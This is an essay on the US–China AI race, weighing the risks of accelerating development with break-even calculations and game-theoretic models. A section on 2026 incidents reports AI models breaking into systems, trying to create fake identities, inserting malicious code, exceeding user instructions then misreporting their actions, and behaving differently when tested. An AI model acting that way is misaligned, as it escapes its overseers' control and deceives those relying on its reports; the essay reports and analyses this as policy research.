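Ding's second concern is cooperation. An agreement to limit AI might one day depend on chip features that let outsiders check how owners use their chips. China is unlikely to accept such features in American chips if Washington has spent years using chips against it. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks Beijing will negotiate more seriously when it is far behind. Neither side offers much evidence, and both could be partly right, since a weaker China may have more reason to want a deal even if it has less reason to trust one.

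### When speed might pay

One speed-up may lead to others, which the formula leaves out. A company with the best model earns more money to spend on chips and attracts better researchers, so it builds the next model sooner. As AI takes over more of the research, having more chips also lets a company do more research. The extra experiments produce better methods, which get more out of every chip. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then becomes a durable lead. Brose's fear of a lead that nobody can close rests on the same mechanism.

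Compounding increases the speed-up, s. Suppose it grows from four months to ten, which leaves ten months less before human-level systems exist. If b, the share of the speed-up that China also gains, stays at 0.75, the lead increases by two and a half months instead of one. If b is 0.25, the lead increases by seven and a half months. There is some reason to expect b to fall as AI does more of the research, because a company can keep its research models private so that nobody else can distil them. A Chinese laboratory that learned the resulting methods would also need enough chips to use them.

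Funding faster development by selling access to models conflicts with the secrecy needed to protect a lead, because Chinese developers can try to distil any model that is widely on sale. A company can sell a weaker model and keep its best one for research, but then it probably earns less and has less to spend on chips.

The need to speed up also depends on b. As long as most American progress leaks to China, going faster adds little to the lead. If controls and better security stopped the leaks and held China to half the American pace, speeding up would widen the lead much more. But the lead would then grow by six months every year even if American developers didn't speed up.

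## What winning is worth and how much risk it would justify

Even if speeding up lengthened the American lead, the extra months would have to be worth the extra danger. That depends on how much better an American win would be than a Chinese one. Advocates of speed seldom say how much better, though plausible answers differ enough to change the acceptable risk about tenfold.

### Better for whom

*Against racing to AGI* distinguishes two claims that people often conflate: that racing serves the national interest, and that racing is morally right because an American win would be much better for the world. Someone might believe the second because democracies seem less likely to abuse overwhelming power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concentrate on the first, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require showing that everyone else gains too. They think their objections defeat both.

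Americans have a lot to lose if China comes to dominate the world, perhaps including their political freedom. People in Brazil or Nigeria would be subject to a foreign superpower's influence whichever country won, and some of them may see only a modest difference between the two. But an AI catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. A risk that seems reasonable to Americans may therefore not be worth taking for the world as a whole.

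The stakes also depend on what winning brings. If the first country with human-level AI can dominate all the others, losing is terrible. If it can't, *Against racing to AGI* points out, the losers may catch up. So the doubts about finding submarines and building factories quickly make a decisive American victory less likely and a Chinese lead less frightening.

### What China might do with a lead

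The strongest case against a Chinese lead is that powerful AI could remove an old limit on authoritarian rule. Dictatorships need people to read messages, make arrests and sometimes fire on crowds, and some of those people may refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could do this work instead. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have already used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. China has also exported such technology to other autocrats.

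Ordinary dictatorships can end when an army changes sides or a ruling party splits, but a government with automated police might never face a mutiny. Amodei has warned that such a government could be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow, in which case the loss could last for generations.

Even with a model six months behind the American frontier, Chinese police could read messages and match faces. To protect people in Xinjiang, the United States would have to keep capable AI out of Chinese hands, or use its own lead to change how China is governed. A slightly longer lead would do neither. It might do more for people in third countries, if their governments bought American systems with better protections instead of Chinese ones.

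Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, complains that people who warn about a Chinese win shift between three threats. China might conquer or topple Western governments. It might gain so much wealth and prestige that other countries would copy its political system. Or it might only make its own government safe from overthrow, which would mainly hurt those who hoped to overthrow it.

Panickssery finds little support for the first threat. China has one foreign military base and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and a large network of allies. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, compared with 3.4% for the United States. As far as Panickssery can tell, China has never attacked a country that it doesn't border, and it has settled most of its land-border disputes peacefully, often taking the smaller share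 of the territory.

That record is less comforting to China's neighbours. China fought India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. A government can also want to control the seas around Japan without wanting to govern American territory.

Panickssery also objects that China may have looked restrained mainly because it was weak. In 1895 a European could have dismissed American industrial growth because the United States had hardly any army and rarely left its own continent, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain. One reader of the essay thought it obvious that China would take over the world if it alone had superintelligence and could do so easily and with little risk of failure. That may be true, but it may also be true of other countries.

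### What an American government might do with one

Anthropic's point about human enforcers also applies outside China. American soldiers and police can refuse an unlawful order, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that protection. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, a danger that *The Manhattan Trap* also stresses.

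Making AI obedient could make this problem worse. A system that perfectly follows its controllers' wishes is unlikely to seize power for itself, but it would be very useful to a small group that wanted to seize power. *Against racing to AGI* therefore treats the misuse of obedient AI as a separate catastrophe, which may become more likely as the risk of AI escaping control falls.

A supporter of speed can answer that the United States has contested elections, independent courts and a free press, whereas in China one party controls the army, the courts and the newspapers. American AI also belongs to several rival companies. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance, it checked the government in a way that few Chinese companies could. These large differences justify valuing an American win more highly than a Chinese one.

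However, moving fast strains some of those checks, because courts and legislatures work slowly. A race also encourages secrecy, because publicity helps competitors, and voters can't hold anyone to account for a project they don't know about. The Manhattan Project that the congressional commission proposed would probably strain the checks most, since it could put the country's most powerful AI under a single programme, much of it secret. Winning by the quickest route might therefore be worth less than winning more slowly.

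### The dangers of going faster

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues name three risks for the United States: that it might lose the race, that racing might provoke a war, and that people might lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and winning would not protect the United States from it.

The worry about control comes from how developers train models. They reward a model for behaving as they want, but they mostly can't see why it behaves that way, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. A model with the wrong aim might look fine until it meets a situation its training didn't cover. Whatever its aim, a capable system will usually achieve it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

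Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of respondents in the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that speed would make matters worse. If development runs twice as fast, each generation of models spends half as long at the frontier, so safety researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

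The same paper fairly presents the opposing argument that findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones, so safety researchers need strong models to study. Capable models can also do safety research. If most progress in safety comes from studying or using such models, slowing down delays that progress as well as the danger. The argument has some force, but it supports reaching a given level of capability soon and then staying there for a while, which is hard for a country in a race.

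Nor would better-behaved AI deal with everything on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list. They count five routes to a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI with the wrong aims takes power.
- People use obedient AI to take power.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting there first.
- One disruption after another wears society down until it collapses.
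- Competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer run things.

A technical solution to control removes only the first of these problems. The others need laws, treaties and working institutions, which take about as long to build as they did before AI.

There is also a humanitarian argument for going faster, because if advanced AI cures diseases, people will die while they wait for it. Bostrom, in a paper on the timing of superintelligence, warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Even if advanced AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, getting it six months sooner would save about 0.4% of the people now alive. If we count only those people, that benefit would justify at most 0.4 percentage points of added risk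 of human extinction. The benefit is worth having, but the added risk it would justify is small next to the risks that people in this debate usually discuss.

### Warnings from 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence about AI escaping control was theoretical or came from artificial experiments. In the summer of 2026, models entered real computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. In the best-known case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta described similar escapes during their tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by American models, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project.

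Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the task was to break into systems, so they are weaker evidence of how models behave in an ordinary office. They are also far less serious than AI taking power. Still, the models went past limits that people had set, in companies that employ some of the world's leading safety researchers. Testing is also becoming less reliable, because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do.

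After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held back some training while Anthropic, its closest rival, carried on. This is some evidence against the view that competition makes caution impossible. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it tightened its network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down.

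A month later OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

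OpenAI probably gave up little. It had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, and two weeks is a small part of a lead of about six months. The episode shows that a leading developer will accept a short delay when its own tests go badly. It is weak evidence of what the same company would do if stopping meant a six-month delay with a Chinese laboratory weeks behind.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on that kind of restraint, since it calls for using a lead to improve safety at the dangerous moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan would work. It requires China to stand by while America builds superintelligence, and then either to accept American terms or to be defeated with losses Americans can bear. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, but President Trump has treated the lead as a reason not to slow down.

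### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show how much added risk a better chance of winning would justify. In this model, an American win has a value of 1, a catastrophe has a value of 0 and a Chinese win has a value of c. Someone who thinks a Chinese win would be half as good as an American one would set c at 0.5.

Suppose that without speeding up, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10% whoever wins. Speeding up raises the chance of winning to 90% and adds x to the risk. All these inputs are illustrative. The two policies are equally good when

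(0.9 − x) × (0.9 + 0.1c) = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2c).

The first term on each side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is the average value of the outcome without one. With c at 0.5, the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second term on the left is 0.95. The two sides are equal when 0.9 − x is 0.81 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.853, which makes x about 0.047. If speeding up adds more than about 4.7 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, it does more harm than good.

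| Value of a Chinese win (c) | Value without speeding up | Value with speed, if it added no risk | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 10.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 4.7 points |
| 0.9 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.9 points |

The top row describes someone who thinks a Chinese win would be as bad as a catastrophe. That view is extreme if the catastrophe is human extinction. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. Some people have gone further, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. In this model, that attitude means c is negative, and if c is −0.5, speeding up would justify almost 16 points of added risk.

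*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) offers a way to check whether such numbers match what people value. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. At that rate, accepting 4.7 percentage points of added extinction risk is equivalent to a loss of about $470,000 for each American. Anyone who sets c at 0.5 values a ten-point better chance of beating China at that much. The Pentagon's whole 2026 budget request was about $3,000 per American. The method is crude for risks this large, but a reader who finds $470,000 absurdly high probably believes in a higher c.

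The result is also sensitive to how much speed raises the chance of winning. If Chinese laboratories pick up most of the American gain, going faster might raise that chance by only two percentage points, from 80% to 82%. With c at 0.5, the added risk that would cancel this benefit then falls from 4.7 percentage points to about 1.

Damage to democratic checks also lowers the tolerable added risk by a surprisingly large amount. Suppose speeding up makes an American win worth 0.97 instead of 1, because the country reaches it with more secrecy and less public control. With c still at 0.5, the tolerable added risk drops to 2.2 points. If the win is worth 0.95, it drops to about half a point. A small loss matters this much because it applies in the 90% of cases in which America wins, while the gain from speed comes from the ten percentage points of probability that shift from a Chinese win to an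 American one.

Nobody knows how much risk speeding up would add, but the amount could be substantial even if each danger grew only slightly. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's five routes to catastrophe are independent and each has a 2% chance, the total risk is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If each has a 3% chance, the total is about 14.1%. That adds 4.5 points, nearly enough to cancel the gain in the middle row of the table. Anyone who thinks most of the five routes are unrealistic will get a much smaller increase and find speeding up easier to justify.

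### Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

The argument so far is based on the assumption that the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever leads. Many Americans would reject that assumption. If Chinese laboratories are more reckless than American ones, keeping them from the lead would itself reduce the risk.

Suppose the risk is 10% if America wins and 20% if China does, and speeding up adds the same amount to both. If c is 0.5, the break-even point rises only from 4.7 to 5.3 points. If c is 0.9, it doubles from 0.9 to 1.8 points. Chinese carelessness therefore strengthens the case for speed most for people who would otherwise mind a Chinese win least. If Chinese developers were the more careful ones, with a risk of 5%, the break-even point for a c of 0.9 would fall to about half a point.

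Anthropic gives the main evidence for the first view. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any results of safety evaluations, and none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese laboratories also often release their models' weights, so anyone can remove whatever safeguards the models have.

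These are real weaknesses, but they mostly concern misuse by outsiders. A model's willingness to help a terrorist may be a poor guide to whether it will ignore its developer's instructions or act on its own. The embarrassing loss-of-control incidents of 2026 involved American models. All the models in the incidents that Axios lists came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 unauthorised actions in the British tests.

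That record doesn't prove that Chinese developers are safer either. American models are more capable, so they become able to do such things first, and American companies and the British government look for this behaviour and publish what they find. A Chinese laboratory might have had a similar incident and kept quiet. Nobody has published a fair comparison, which would need models of equal ability under equal scrutiny.

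Beijing might also be able to halt a dangerous project more easily than Washington, because it can give orders to every laboratory in the country. In America, a company that stops out of caution can lose its customers to a less careful one. But Beijing would have to want to halt the project, and the Party journal's warning about AI escaping human control is only a hint that it might.

Each side's caution will depend partly on how close the race is. Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make both governments reluctant to regulate. That is a good reason to want a comfortable lead, which chip controls could provide without speeding up AI development.

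Even a clear American win may not protect anyone from Chinese carelessness. A Chinese laboratory that reaches the same capability eight months later can still lose control of its system. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a form of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides what happens to everyone. Winning removes this danger only if the United States can stop everyone else from building such systems or defend the world against one that escapes. Stopping everyone else would take something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody has yet built the necessary defences.

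The United States could also make a Chinese lead less dangerous by sharing what it learns about AI safety, since no government gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing ways to keep AI under control would follow the same logic, but with a greater drawback. Unlike permissive action links, which don't make a warhead more powerful, a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army.

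## The race as a single choice

How much the United States gains by going faster depends partly on how China responds, and China's gain depends partly on how the United States responds. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these. Supporters of speed often use its most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, to argue that both countries will race even if both would rather not. Critics reply that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for this race.

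### Three games

In the simplest version, each country chooses once whether to restrain itself or race, without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a country, all things considered. In each pair below, the American payoff comes first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

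A country's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is the best reply in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. Aschenbrenner's reason for calling a safety treaty fanciful has the same structure, since each side would gain by breaking the treaty and would expect the other to break it.

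Now suppose that a country racing alone may well lose control of what it builds, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. A country still does best by racing if the other races, but if the other holds back, it now does best by holding back too, because mutual restraint gives it 3 instead of 2.5. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. It has two equilibria, mutual racing and mutual restraint, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

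Whether both countries show restraint or both race depends on trust. Let p be the probability, as the United States sees it, that China will restrain itself. Restraint gives the United States an average payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Racing gives it 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Restraint is better when 1.5p is more than 1, so p has to exceed two thirds. A government that is 60% sure China will restrain itself will therefore race, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint.

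The same calculation works for any stag hunt. Restraint has a loss if the other side races (here 2 − 1 = 1) and a gain if the other side holds back (here 3 − 2.5 = 0.5). To choose restraint, a country needs its confidence that the other side will hold back to exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds.

In the third game, the lone racer's payoff is back to 4 and the payoff for mutual racing falls to 0, perhaps because two careless countries would end up in a war. This is chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each country now wants to race if the other yields and to yield if the other races.

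| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Race |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Restrain if p is above 2/3 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race if p is above 1/2 |

Trust has opposite effects in the last two games. In a stag hunt, a country races because it fears that the other will, whereas in chicken it races because it expects the other to give way. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) treats the stag hunt as a model of mutual fear and chicken as a model of preemption and deterrence. In chicken, it makes sense for a president to rule out "putting on brakes" if Beijing believes the statement and hasn't already said the same. In a stag hunt, the same statement makes it more likely that both countries race.

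Much of the dispute over racing is therefore about which numbers belong in the table. Someone who expects the winner to keep control and gain a lot will write 4 for the lone racer, and someone who expects the winner to lose control will write 2.5 or less. Watching how countries behave won't settle the dispute, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Grace (2026) makes this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* by describing cities that each race to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show that they should be, since that depends on what is inside the horses.

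### Where the payoffs come from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by three current RAND researchers (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses a model to derive the payoffs from a few assumptions about the race.

Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets human-level AI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for accidents, misuse and the risk of war.

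If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 60 = 12. When both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 70. If c is 5, a country that accelerates alone can expect 77, so it will accelerate. If c is 20, it can expect only 62, so it does better to hold back as long as the other country does.

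The incentive to hurry depends less on the size of the prize, A, than on the gap between first and second. If AI brings vast benefits but most of them reach the second country anyway, neither country has much reason to hurry. Spillover also weakens the incentive, because if China picks up most of any American speed-up, accelerating barely changes who wins and x is close to 0.5. At an x of 0.45, the gain in the example shrinks from 12 to 3, and even a loss of 5 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

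Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic because, in their model, it would require, among other things, that the slower country be more likely to win. But that result depends on their assumption that a second country accelerating adds no further danger. If c is instead 5 when one country accelerates and 25 when both do, the game becomes chicken. A country facing an accelerating rival can then expect 45 if it also accelerates and 53 if it doesn't, while accelerating alone still yields 77. The researchers list the assumption about added danger among those that later work might change.

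Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a harsher game but reaches a similar conclusion. In its basic model, the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other, though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI with the wrong aims.

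### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that anyone who accepts two of their opponents' assumptions should want to avoid a race. The assumptions, which they don't defend, are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

The first danger is that a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would strike first. China might attack American data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles, in the hope that a limited attack would bring only a limited response. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, none of them attractive:

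- China might not realise what is at stake, but then America has no need to race.
- America might hide the project, but a project this big needs enormous data centres, and a rival would notice them.
- China might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that America has no lead to spend on safety.

Better security doesn't remove the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the results, faster American AI development helps China keep up. If they can't, China has more reason to use force.

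Even if the project survives all this, its developer could lose control of the AI. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its developer's army too, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing the race. Losing control is also more likely than it would be with a weaker technology. To give one country a decisive lead, the AI would have to improve faster than rivals could react, which would leave researchers very little time to check whether the methods that controlled one version still worked on the next.

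The last danger is that the operators of an obedient AI could misuse it at home. They would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the American government as they would over China. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), asks how courts could enforce their rulings against them.

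To win, a country has to survive all three dangers. Even if it has an 80% chance of surviving each, it has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of surviving them all. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would race only if they expected the other side to, which makes the game a stag hunt, or what they call a "trust dilemma". In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the earlier formula, restraint is then the better choice for a country that is more than 11% confident, or 1 ÷ (1 + 8), that the other will hold back. They therefore say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

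Another example in the same paper suggests a much higher figure. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers that outcome just as disastrous as losing control. In that case, racing is the safer choice, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. Stopping would be safer only if the United States were more than 90% sure that China would stop too.

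The two figures differ so much because the example leaves out war and the loss of democracy. If all three dangers together gave racing a 40% chance of disaster, the United States would need to be only 60% sure. So the argument depends heavily on how large the other two dangers are. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to take them seriously but don't estimate them.

The argument also depends on the assumption that governments put survival first. A leader who wants to dominate the world, or simply to win the race, may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which recreates the prisoner's dilemma. The argument also has little force against people who expect AI to provide only a modest military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that America can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

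### A halt out of self-interest

An AI that escapes control would hurt both its developer and the developer's enemies. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad that would have to be before a selfish government preferred to pause development. Unlike the RAND researchers, they allow for one country being ahead of the other.

In the model, a country that halts removes the risk of catastrophe from its own AI. A country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, but is also more likely to win. With the first set of numbers, if only one of two evenly matched countries races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries.

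For two countries that are level, their formulas give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each country halts whatever the other does.

These thresholds are easier to judge on the scale used for the break-even calculation, where a catastrophe is worth 0, an American win 1 and a Chinese win c. A C of 1.6 corresponds to a c of about 0.61. In this model, someone who thinks a Chinese win is half as good as an American one should race, while someone who thinks it is 90% as good should halt even if China carries on.

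The first threshold drops to about 0.8 if losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, or if Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Greater uncertainty favours restraint here because it makes speed a less reliable way to win.

The results change again when one country is well ahead. In one example, C is 2.5 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. If the leader halts and the follower races, the leader still wins 62% of the time, and it prefers that to a mutual race. The follower keeps racing because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The result counts against hopes for a mutual halt, but also against the claim that America can never gain by slowing down alone.

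The essay *Pause from Behind* argues that the follower should stop first. If it can't win, it might as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful, and once it stops, the leader can stop too without losing its lead. The argument works only if the follower has no chance of catching up, prefers living under the leader to an AI takeover, and would gain too little from second place to keep racing for it. China is only months behind and has plenty of uses for second-best AI, so it has little reason to stop now.

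The weakest part of the moratorium model is its assumption that a halt removes the whole risk. If researchers used the time badly, or needed more capable models to make progress, a halt would achieve less and countries would need a higher C to choose it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language summary of the model, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest governments have not reached the threshold for a halt. It does argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cites open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made winning the race official policy.

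### How much trust a dangerous race requires

The commentator Hunter Ash gives one of the clearest arguments that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to fire back deters others. But Ash argues that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If China secretly builds one and keeps control of it, a United States that held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

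The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* replies that the 50% figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Suppose the payoff is 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, W for winning, −W for losing, and −D for a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is better than mutual restraint only if q is below W ÷ (W + D). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt.

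That formula doesn't include how badly the loser fares, so fear of a Chinese victory can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the loser's outcome does affect how much trust a country needs, which the essay says little about. If both countries build, each has an even chance of winning, so holding back while the other builds leaves a country (1 − q)W worse off than building too. Putting this into the earlier formula gives a required confidence of (1 − q)W ÷ qD.

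| Chance of catastrophe (q) | Confidence needed if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if it is 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough | 19% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 30% | 26% | 2% |

Just above the threshold, restraint is possible in theory but requires near-certainty about the other side. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the 63% in the middle row rises to 84%. Ash's fear is therefore a reason to demand strong assurances from China, though it doesn't show that restraint is hopeless.

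A reader of the essay questioned whether the benefit of winning is so much smaller than the harm of a catastrophe. A leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing may see the choice as one between dying in a few decades and living indefinitely. The essay's author answered that few officials think this way. The reader replied that officials would start to around the time they began to take extinction seriously, since both ideas come from expecting very powerful AI.

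"Restraint" also refers to different policies in these works. For the RAND researchers, it means developing AI at an ordinary pace rather than a faster and less careful one, so their model applies directly to the question of speeding up. In the moratorium paper it means a temporary halt, and in *The Manhattan Trap* and the August essay it means not building superintelligence at all. A government could decide against speeding up based on the RAND model and still reject a halt.

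### What governments believe

All this assumes that governments know which game they are in. A president might think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. If that president puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, they will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true chance is 30%. Hegseth's AI strategy states a similar belief, that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders can also overestimate what a rival's AI could do.

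One country that would race whatever the other does is enough to start a race. If Americans see the stag hunt in the table above while Chinese leaders see the prisoner's dilemma, China races, and the United States, knowing this, does better by racing too.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) studied two states that would almost certainly rather not arm, though neither can be sure of the other's preference. They proved that even an arbitrarily small chance that a state wants to arm whatever its rival does can make an arms race certain.

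Suppose 5% of possible governments would race whatever happened, and the others vary evenly, from none to 100%, in how much confidence they need that their rival will hold back. Those that need more than 95% confidence will also race, which brings the total to about 10%. Governments that need more than 90% then race too, and the total rises to 14%. This continues until every government races. The process never starts if no government needs more than, say, 90% confidence, so the danger is greatest when restraint is only slightly better than racing.

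The first reply to this objection is that beliefs can change. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma only while both players think they can race and win, and that evidence about losing control could change their minds. The escapes of 2026 are such evidence, and the warning in the Party's journal suggests that at least some people in Beijing are open to it. But if researchers found better ways to control AI, the chance of catastrophe would fall, and a stag hunt could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

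*Arms Races and Negotiations* also shows that if states determined to arm are rare enough, communication between the two sides can bring the chance of a race close to zero, even when neither side can prove what it says.

Another reply is that a mistaken belief explains why a country races but doesn't make racing a good idea. An adviser in Washington should work out American payoffs from the best available estimate of the danger, whatever the president thinks. But the adviser can't correct Chinese leaders' beliefs and has to use them, mistaken or not, to predict what China will do. American restraint therefore makes sense only if the danger is real and Chinese leaders are likely enough to see it, or if the danger is so great that restraint is best even when China races.

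Governments also don't control the pace of development as fully as these games assume. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Even if two governments trusted each other completely, they would still have to stop their own companies from racing.

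## Models of speed and safety during a race

A country in a race repeatedly decides how fast to go and how much testing to skip, while its rival decides the same things. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of these decisions. In these models, rivals usually accept more danger than they would if they acted together, but the models differ on whether a clear lead makes the race safer.

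### Giving up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and much-cited paper, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 therefore has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, however careful the losers were.

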